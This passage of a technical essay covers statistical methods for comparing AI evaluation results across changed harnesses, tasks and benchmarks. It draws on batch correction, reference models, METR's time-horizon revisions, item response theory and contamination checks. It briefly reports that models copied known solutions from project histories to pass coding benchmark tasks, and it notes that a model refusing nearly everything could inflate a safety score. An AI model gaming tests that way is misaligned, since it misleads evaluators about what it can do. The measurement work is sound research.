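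A second dataset, from the original ComBat paper, gave 1,003 findings after ComBat correction and 377 when the analysis included batch as a variable instead. The first of its three batches had 6 treated and 2 control samples, the second had 3 treated and 4 control, and the third had 9 treated and 6 control. The formula gives an effective sample size of 6.8, close to the nominal 7.2, so imbalance can explain only a small part of the difference in findings. ComBat also evens out the spread of the batches, which may have contributed to the difference.

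### Designs and analyses that keep the uncertainty

The best remedy is to balance the tests in advance. If each setup in the example had tested three models of each kind, the effective sample would have been 1.5 + 1.5, or 3, with no loss from imbalance. This requires keeping the old setup running for some new models and testing some older models under the new setup. Testing the same reference models under both setups is even more efficient, as the next section explains.

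Even with a balanced design, ComBat can remove real differences when batches are tiny. When Oytam and colleagues applied it to 12 samples in three batches, each with one sample from every condition, it removed 23% of the variance due to the treatments. Their own method, Harman, lets the user limit the risk of removing real differences, which it estimates from how far apart the batch averages would normally fall by chance. Harman can handle batches that differ in composition, but if every new model had its own setup, it could remove real progress as if it were a batch effect.

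When the data are already unbalanced, Nygaard and colleagues recommend estimating both effects in a single analysis. This is one-step correction, as opposed to two-step correction, which first cleans the data and then analyzes them. For misbehavior rates, a one-step model could be

logit(p) = μ + version + setup + version × setup

Here p is the probability of misbehavior, μ is the baseline, and the last term allows setups to affect versions differently. Hardy and colleagues used a similar model with additional terms for tasks and benchmarks. An evaluator can estimate the last term only if several versions have run under more than one setup.

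Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, compared the approaches on simulated data. The team included Johnson, who had co-developed ComBat. They copied the layout of a bladder cancer study in which three of the five batches contained only cancer samples or only controls. They simulated 20,000 genes, 2,000 of which truly differed between cancer samples and controls.

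| Method | False positives, similar spread across batches | False positives, very different spread | Real differences found, very different spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 22.6% | 93.1% |
| One-step | 5.1% | 8.1% | 90.0% |
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 18.3% | 3.4% | 98.2% |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 0.6% | 94.0% |

ComBat+Cor is a two-step method that carries the uncertainty from batch correction into the final test. It uses each sample's batch to calculate how the errors in the corrected readings are correlated, and the test accounts for that correlation. In the Copaxone data, Li, Zhang and colleagues found 1,928 differentially expressed genes with ordinary ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor, although other analyses of the same data have found some.

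When the batches differed greatly in spread, ordinary ComBat had fewer false positives than one-step correction and found more of the real differences, because the one-step regression assumes equal spread. With a balanced layout and similar spread, ordinary ComBat's false-positive rate was 6.8%, and every corrected analysis found nearly all the real differences. For AI scores, a one-step analysis of the run counts is usually the better starting point, since the evaluator has every run and doesn't need to produce a "clean" dataset for others.

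### Bounding the setup effect

None of these methods helps if the old version ran only under the old setup and the new version only under the new one. The evaluator can still bound the real change by assuming a plausible range for the setup effect, an approach economists call partial identification. If the measured change is D and the setup effect lies between L and U, the real change lies between D − U and D − L.

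The agent's measured misbehavior rate rose by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.4. Suppose the evaluator believes that the new setup could have lowered the measured rate by up to 1 point or raised it by up to 3. Ignoring random error, the real change would be an increase of 1 to 5 points. Subtracting 3 from the lower end of the confidence interval and adding 1 to the upper end gives a range of −1.4 to 7.4 points. The data are consistent with a slight improvement, no change or a serious deterioration.

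If the setup effect were at most 1 point in either direction, the range would be 0.6 to 7.4 points, and the evaluator could conclude that the agent had got worse. If the new setup added 1.6 points or more to the measured change, there would be no clear evidence of deterioration. An evaluator can publish this 1.6-point threshold without choosing a range for the setup effect, and readers can then judge whether the new setup could have had so large an effect.

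The range should reflect what changed. A small increase in memory may justify a narrow range, but a new harness rarely does. An average from earlier studies is a poor guide to a single model. Gringras's third harness shifted individual models' sycophancy scores by amounts ranging at least from −16.8 to +18.8 points. With limits that wide, a measured rise of 4 points would provide almost no evidence about the agent.

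## Measuring the same models under the old and new setups

An evaluator can measure the setup effect, rather than assume a range for it, by running a reference model, which is an unchanged AI model, under both the old and the new setup. Because the model is unchanged, any difference between its two scores comes from the setup, apart from random error. The evaluator can then subtract that difference from the change in the tracked system's score. In what follows, the system under test is the model alone, and the harness is part of the setup.

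### Reference samples and traveling subjects

Microarray researchers were using this design by 2008. In one early case, a California laboratory processed blood from teenagers with muscular dystrophy and an Ohio laboratory processed blood from healthy teenagers, so disease and laboratory were completely confounded. But every batch also contained genetic material from the same pooled blood sample. Any systematic difference between those identical samples had to come from the processing, and the researchers used that difference to correct the teenagers' samples.

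Brain imaging researchers can compare hospitals by scanning the same people at each one. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, scanned the same nine healthy men at each of 12 sites, in 411 sessions. They also had scans of 805 patients and healthy volunteers from nine of the sites. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together.

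Yamashita and colleagues distinguish two reasons why sites differ. Measurement bias comes from the scanner and its settings. Sampling bias is a real difference between the people each site recruits, as when one hospital sees a different type of depression from another. The patient data cannot separate the two, because each site has its own scanner and its own patients. The traveling men have no sampling bias, because the same nine went everywhere. In simplified form, the two sets of scans follow these equations:

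patients and volunteers: reading = average + scanner + recruitment + disorder + error

travelers: reading = average + scanner + person + error

The scanner term is the same in both equations. Fitting them together lets the travelers' scans determine that term, and the model attributes the remaining differences between sites to recruitment.

| Source of difference | Typical size across connections |
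|---|---|
| Individual travelers | 0.066 |
| Scanners | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy volunteers | 0.027 |
| Recruitment of patients | 0.021–0.022 |

Differences between scanners were typically larger than the effects of the disorders being studied. To test the traveling-subject correction, the researchers estimated it from half of the data and applied it to the other half. It reduced measurement bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. The test somewhat favored the traveling-subject method because the same nine men appeared in both halves. If a scanner affected those men in an unusual way, the correction would fit them better than it fits other people. ComBat did best at predicting age and identifying depression, but it did worse than no correction at identifying schizophrenia.

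In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) scanned the same 14 adults on four machines within three months. The measured volumes differed significantly between machines in 40 of 82 brain regions. They then used the adults' scans to correct the scans of 116 children with ADHD and 178 without it.

| Reduction compared with uncorrected data | Traveling subjects | ComBat |
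|---|---|---|
| Scanner differences | 14% | 45% |
| Recruitment differences, children without ADHD | 8% (not significant) | 34% |
| Recruitment differences, children with ADHD | 10% (not significant) | 35% |

ComBat removed more of the scanner differences, but it also removed about a third of the estimated real differences between children at different sites. The two methods worked equally well on the traveling adults, who were the same people at every site. The estimates for the children are less certain because site and scanner effects are hard to separate with four scanners across three sites.

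After the traveling-subject correction, ten brain regions were significantly smaller in children with ADHD, compared with three after ComBat. But the children with ADHD were more than two years younger on average. When Shou and colleagues matched the groups by age, sex and handedness, only one region remained significant, and it was the same region under both methods. The larger number of findings is therefore poor evidence that the traveling-subject correction was better.

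The travelers were also adults, with an average age of 32, so the correction works only if the machines distort children's scans in the same way as adults'. Reference models require a similar assumption.

### Correcting the rise from 6% to 10%

In the earlier example, an agent's measured misbehavior rate rose from 6% to 10% after both the agent and the setup had changed. Suppose the evaluator also runs a reference model 1,000 times under each setup, and the model misbehaves in 5% of runs under the old setup and 8% under the new one.

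The first step is to convert the agent's rates to logits and take the difference:

logit(0.10) − logit(0.06) = −2.1972 − (−2.7515) = 0.554

The same calculation for the reference model gives the setup effect:

logit(0.08) − logit(0.05) = −2.4423 − (−2.9444) = 0.502

Subtracting the setup effect leaves the estimated change in the agent:

0.554 − 0.502 = 0.052

Adding this to the agent's original logit gives −2.7515 + 0.052, or about −2.70. Converted back to a rate, this means the new version would have misbehaved in about 6.3% of runs under the old setup, so most of the apparent deterioration disappears.

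The correction also adds uncertainty. The variance of each logit is approximately 1/(runs with misbehavior) + 1/(runs without it). Before the correction, the standard error of the agent's change is

√(1/60 + 1/940 + 1/100 + 1/900) = 0.17

The reference model adds four more terms:

√(0.0288 + 1/50 + 1/950 + 1/80 + 1/920) = 0.25

Here 0.0288 is the sum of the agent's four terms. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.44 to 0.55. Starting from a rate of 6%, that corresponds to a new rate between 3.9% and 9.9%. The evaluator no longer has good evidence that the agent got worse, but cannot conclude that it stayed the same. (These formulas treat all trials as independent. Pairing the scores by task would usually reduce the error.)

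The calculation assumes that the new setup shifts both models by the same amount on the logit scale. If it adds the same number of percentage points to each model's rate, the agent's corrected rate is 10% − 3%, or 7%. If the new judge wrongly flags a fixed share of innocent runs, that share must be 3.2% to explain the rise in the reference model's rate, and the agent's corrected rate is 7.1%.

The three answers are close because the reference model's misbehavior rate is close to the agent's. Suppose the judge flags 3.2% of innocent runs, but the reference model misbehaves in 30% of runs under the old setup. Its measured rate would rise only to 32.2%, a shift of 0.10 on the logit scale. Subtracting that shift from the agent's change would give a corrected rate of 9.1% instead of the correct 7.1%.

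### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

The evaluation group METR used this design when it revised one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human completion time, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

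In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the test software and the tasks. METR replaced Vivaria, its own software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The number of tasks grew from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. The table shows the models' time horizons in minutes.

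| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

The confidence intervals for these horizons are the wrong way to check whether the software made a difference. They are wide and overlap heavily, but they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both kinds of software ran the same tasks. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task with a paired t-test. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

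On the old tasks, the five horizons were on average 6% shorter with Inspect, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% shorter to 31% longer. o3's horizon was shorter with Inspect on the old tasks but not on the new ones. METR concluded that the revision came mostly from the new tasks and random noise, and relatively little from the software.

The combined revision moved older and newer models in opposite directions.

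| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Part of the reason may be that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. In that range, which includes the time horizons of both versions of GPT-4, a small change in a model's success rate can change its time horizon a lot.

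Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed. That raises the implied growth in a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

METR had also re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, so the two trends are based on different sets of models. But the difference remains when the same models are compared. From the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days with the old estimates and 151 days with the new ones. If METR had updated only Opus 4.5's estimate and kept the old one for GPT-4, the result would have been 167 days, which would have hidden most of the revision's effect.

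The new doubling time is within the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval, too, describes the results that entirely new tasks might give. Most of the tasks were the same, so the trend moved more than the interval suggests. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Neither doubling time is simply the correct one, because each describes progress on its own set of tasks.

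METR prefers the new set because it has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. This made the horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. However, METR has measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days after the revision, but the new trend line reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The unchanged figure is therefore only a partial test of whether the revision affected the longer-term trend.

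### METR's later corrections

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. The fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Strong models succeed on most of the available tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives them a longer horizon. METR reported later that month that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

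METR could apply the corrected formula to saved results, so it did not need to run any models again. An evaluator who changes only the analysis can do the same to measure exactly how the change affects every model's results.

The same analysis shows that horizon estimates for the strongest models had become unstable. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the 12-hour estimate by 40%, to just over 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

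Trends can be more robust than the individual estimates behind them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is unaffected by an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, but an error that grows with task length would change it. METR could have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

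In February 2026, METR also tested whether its simple harnesses were limiting models' performance by comparing them with the developers' own coding products, Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5. It resampled the data at random many times. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the harnesses are interchangeable, because the test covered two models and the intervals around time horizons are wide. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with one of its in-house harnesses and GPT-5 with the other, so a correction based on one model could be wrong for the other. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, so a setup effect measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

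METR's new tasks soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes them as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete almost all of them. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements with these tasks are unreliable above 16 hours.

METR published a further revision in November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

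### Choosing reference models

The best reference for a new version of a system is usually the old version. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example can still run the old agent, and it misbehaves in 9.5% of runs under the new setup. The evaluator can then compare the new agent's 10% directly with this rate, without assuming anything about how the setup affects other models. The standard error is 0.15 on the logit scale, compared with 0.25 for the correction based on a separate reference model. Running the new agent under the old setup would work the same way.

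Often neither comparison is possible, because the developer has withdrawn the old version and the old harness cannot run the new one. Several other models can then serve as references. If there are R of them, each with the same results as the reference model in the example, the standard error of the corrected change is

SE = √(0.0288 + 0.0346/R + τ²(1 + 1/R))

The first term is the random error in the agent's scores and the second is the random error in the reference scores. τ is the standard deviation of the setup effect across models.

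| Reference models | SE if the setup affects all models equally (τ = 0) | SE if effects vary between models (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few reference models. If effects vary between models, even unlimited references leave a large error, because they don't measure how the setup affects this agent. A single reference model also gives no information about τ, so an evaluator who uses only one may report a standard error of 0.25 when the true figure is 0.49.

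The reference models should show the measured behavior at rates similar to the tracked system's, because the correction then depends less on the choice of scale. If the evaluator tracks many systems, the reference models should also cover the whole range of scores. METR's revision shortened GPT-4's estimated horizon and lengthened GPT-5's, so a correction based on models from only one end of the range would have moved estimates at the other end in the wrong direction.

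A reference model must also be able to register the effect. One that fails every task under both setups shows very little about how the new setup treats stronger models, and the same is true of one that never misbehaves. This becomes a problem as tests get harder. One of METR's new tasks asks models to design an AI evaluation, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not judge a single one useful. If every model fails, no choice of references will help. Evaluators therefore need to add stronger references over time, while the older ones still produce informative scores. (A later section explains how shared questions can connect an easy test to a harder one.)

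If all the reference models are replaced at every change of setup, the errors accumulate. In the example, the setup effect estimated from one reference model has a standard error of √0.0346, or 0.19. After four changes, each measured with a different reference model, the estimated total setup effect has a standard error of √(4 × 0.0346), or 0.37. If one model has run under every setup, comparing its first and last scores directly gives a standard error of about 0.19.

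Companies regularly withdraw models, so evaluators need to plan for this. METR ran a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks with the old software before the developer retired them. Without those runs, it would have had fewer early models for estimating the new trend. An evaluator can also run the reference models alongside every regular test, so that their scores under the old setup already exist if that setup later becomes unusable. Evaluators should still run them under the old setup once more just before a switch, because a change in their scores would show that the old setup had already drifted.

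Open-weight models are the safest long-term references because an evaluator can keep a copy of the weights. To isolate the effect of a new harness, the evaluator should also keep the inference engine and hardware the same. METR looks for providers with stable and correct inference when it tests open models.

Very old models may not work under a modern setup. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because running them would have required major changes to how the harness handles tools. The older models would then have been running under a different setup from the newer ones.

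The people in the brain imaging studies had to visit every site, which Yamashita and colleagues call costly and time-consuming. An evaluator can run copies of a reference model under both setups at the same time, paying for the computing and any human grading.

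## Changing the test questions while keeping the scale

Reference models are less useful when an evaluator replaces easy questions with much harder ones, because models that did well on the old test may fail every question on the new one. The evaluator can also connect the two tests by keeping some of the old questions in the new version. Exam designers have long used shared questions to compare people who took different versions of a test. Here the system under test is only the model, and the questions are part of the setup.

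### Why evaluators have to replace questions

Some questions become too easy. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets of harmful requests in the safety suite HELM Safety. On three of them, average pass rates were 92% to 94%, which leaves little room to tell models apart.

Other questions leak into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they knew details that the tests required but the problem descriptions left out.

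The replacement lasted only a few months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A parallel review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%).

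The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, and some prompts are vague or misleading, so good solutions fail. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

The top score is itself suspicious. It means a model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks the main fault was tests that check too little, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks that should have been unfairly hard. The agents' lower count of broken tasks gives a minimum of 26. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, but copying is another likely reason, given how often Cursor found Opus 4.8 retrieving known fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had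 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

OpenAI's estimate leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is a narrower category than "broken".

### One scale for models and questions

Removing bad questions is fairly easy. An evaluator who has saved the grade for each question can rescore every old model on the questions that remain. Adding new questions is harder, because the old models have never answered them.

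Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, deals with this by estimating the properties of each question separately from the ability of whoever answers it. In its two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% of the time when a is 2. On a safety test, a "correct" answer is a safe one, and θ is the tendency to give safe answers.

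METR's time horizon curve has the same form, where θ is the logarithm of the horizon and b is the logarithm of the human completion time. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, whereas item response models usually estimate difficulty from the test-takers' own answers.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts often set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If an evaluator gives an old test to old models and a new test to new models, and analyzes each separately this way, both groups will average 0, however much the models have improved. Questions that appear in both tests reveal the difference, because their estimated difficulty is lower in the stronger group's analysis.

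| Shared question | Difficulty in the old analysis | Difficulty in the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

A straight line converts new values to old ones:

old = A × new + B

A = SD(old)/SD(new) = 1.118/0.894 = 1.25

B = mean(old) − A × mean(new) = 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.8) = 1.5

The new models' average ability of 0 becomes 1.5 on the old scale, so they are on average 1.5 units more able than the old models. A new model's ability of 0.8 becomes 2.5. The same line converts the difficulties of all the new questions, including those that no old model was given.

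Four shared questions are too few in practice. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) cites an experiment in which sets of 10 to 30 shared questions worked well but a set of five did not. Its own simulations gave inadequate results with fewer than 100 test-takers, and few evaluators have run 100 models under one setup.

### When a shared question drifts

The calculation assumes that a shared question is equally hard for old and new models of the same ability. A leak breaks this assumption if only the newer models have trained on the question. Suppose question 4 has leaked and its difficulty in the new analysis is −0.6 instead of 0.4. A rises to 1.80 and B to 2.39, so one leaked question raises the estimated improvement from 1.5 units to 2.39.

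To look for drift, the evaluator can convert each new difficulty to the old scale and compare it with the original. *How much item drift is too much?* cites a common rule that random shifts below 0.5 logits do little harm. (With a discrimination of 1, a logit is one unit of this scale.) But the leaked question has also distorted the conversion line. That question now comes out 0.69 units too easy, and question 3 comes out 0.67 units too hard even though it has not changed, so an evaluator who applied the rule mechanically would throw out both.

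A safer procedure is to leave out one question at a time. Only leaving out question 4 makes the other three fit a line exactly and returns the estimated improvement to 1.5. With real data the fit is never exact, and dropping too many questions weakens the link. *Finding Stability* (2022), a report from the testing organization ACT, compared five ways of flagging unstable questions. Two kept errors low while removing relatively few questions, and one of these simply compared each question's change with how much questions had changed in the past.

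All such checks assume that most shared questions are stable. If all four shared questions had leaked and become one unit easier in the new analysis, they would still fit a perfect line and pass the checks, and the estimated improvement would be 2.75.

Psychometricians also test questions one by one for differential item functioning, which means that a question is easier for one group than for an equally able other group. One version is a regression:

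logit(P) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂ × newer

"Newer" is 1 for recent models and 0 for older ones, and θ should be estimated from other questions. A positive β₂ means newer models do better on this question than their general ability predicts. With several rounds of testing, evaluators can also look for gradual drift. *Detection of item parameter drift over multiple test administrations* (DeMars, 2004) simulated three to five rounds and found that two of three methods nearly always detected drift, with false alarms close to the intended rate.

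These tests need old and new groups that overlap in ability, and AI models often don't. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried grouping models by whether they were released before or after a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, none was old enough to be certainly uncontaminated on 9 of the 11 benchmarks. In a set of 69, the uncontaminated models were few and weak, and the apparent effect of exposure on GSM8K was strongly positive or negative depending on how the questions were averaged.

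Xiao and Cheng therefore compared each model with itself, using existing results on original questions and on paraphrases that test the same skill. A model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording. They checked this with small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models' advantage on the original wording was 18.7 points larger than a clean model's. Models trained only on legitimate material showed no such advantage.

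On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording had made the questions harder. Without the subtraction, an evaluator would have mistaken this drop for evidence of leaks, even in clean models.

The 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997. Removing the 215 questions with unusually large gaps did not change the ranking, since most of those gaps came from the rewording. A second set of newly written questions confirmed an advantage in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs.

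This is much more reassuring for leaderboards than for trends, because a leak that adds ten points to every new model's score can exaggerate progress without changing the models' order. The method also measures leaks relative to other models, so it misses any that affect all of them equally. To protect a trend, evaluators can keep the shared questions private, or write equivalent new questions and give both versions to old and new models.

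### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most published results give only an average score for each benchmark, not grades for individual questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses these averages by treating each benchmark as a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores that cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The current index has 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

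The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through shared models rather than shared questions. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a model that has taken only the second can still be placed on the common scale. The formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with capability in place of ability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

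Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two values have no uncertainty by definition, so an error in the measured gap between them stretches or shrinks every other gap. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its position on the scale.

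The original analysis estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The estimates tracked METR's time horizons closely (R² = 0.85). Growth seemed to nearly double around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. An apparent acceleration in the index therefore justifies little more than further investigation.

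Another weakness is that many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If evaluators tend to run newer models in better harnesses, the index will count some of the harnesses' effect as model capability.

A single ability score also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers and replaces the single ability score with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

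### Adding benchmarks without changing old results

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so new data can change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using fixed parameter calibration, a method from educational testing. It estimates the properties of the first benchmark's questions and keeps a representative subset. When a new benchmark is added, it estimates the new questions' properties while holding those of the old questions constant, much as ComBat can hold a reference batch constant. A new model then answers only the representative questions, and the method predicts its score on each full benchmark.

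Habba and colleagues tested this with 395 models on six benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding the datasets in random order. With 100 questions per dataset, predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores. Errors did not build up as the suite grew, and the results were about as good as those from re-estimating everything each time.

| Questions kept per dataset | Rank correlation, fixed parameters | Rank correlation, random questions |
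|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks, 25 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Six benchmarks, 100 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MMLU subjects, 25 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MMLU subjects, 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The advantage over picking questions at random is modest, and it disappears on MMLU. The high MMLU figure is also less impressive because it uses 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, about 40% of the whole test.

The method also needed about 100 reference models before it became reliable on the six benchmarks. Because the datasets were already public and the order of arrival was random, the experiment could not test what happens when a retained question leaks years later. The question's old difficulty value would stay fixed, so every newer model that had memorized the question would appear more able than it is.

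### Behaviors that do not fit one scale

An ability scale is most plausible when a system that can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones. Behaviors such as deception and sabotage may not follow this pattern. One model might flatter users but never hide its mistakes, while another does the reverse, so neither is simply more deceptive than the other.

Existing safety tests do not fit a single scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete data. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing harmful requests (correlation 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise an average safety score by making a model refuse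 nearly everything.

A single benchmark can measure several behaviors. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues gave each type its own scale, they predicted withheld results for 81 models better than with any single scale. The copyright questions differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it.

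Changing the mix of questions can change scores even when the AI models being tested stay the same. Suppose one model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 40% of copyright requests, while another refuses 75% and 85%. If a quarter of the questions concern copyright and the rest concern dangerous requests, both score 77.5%. If the next version drops the copyright questions, the scores become 90% and 75%. A single-ability statistical model fitted to the old test would give the two AI models the same ability estimate and could not predict this gap.

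A second dimension can also look like drift. On a single HarmBench scale, Stewart and colleagues found 13 questions on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability behaved differently. With a separate scale for each type, only one such question remained. An evaluator who deleted all 13 as faulty might have removed real differences between the models. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scales may also have hidden some real differences.

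For some tendencies, more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a reckless agent and an overcautious one can both choose badly. They replace the rising curve with a hill:

P ∝ [1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − l)))] × [1/(1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

Success is likely when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The model worked for tendencies such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, which the researchers shifted by prompting. Combining tendencies with capabilities predicted behavior better than using either alone.

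Sabotage probably doesn't need a lower limit, because a model can't sabotage too little. But measuring it does require separating tendency from capability, because a model that never sabotages a task may be unwilling or unable, and a single θ can't distinguish the two. Misbehavior is also rare, and a question on which no model misbehaves can't link two tests, because the answers give only a rough bound on its difficulty. Until there is better evidence that these behaviors share a scale, evaluators should link each one separately, using shared questions on which at least some models misbehave.

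## What happens when an AI judge is replaced

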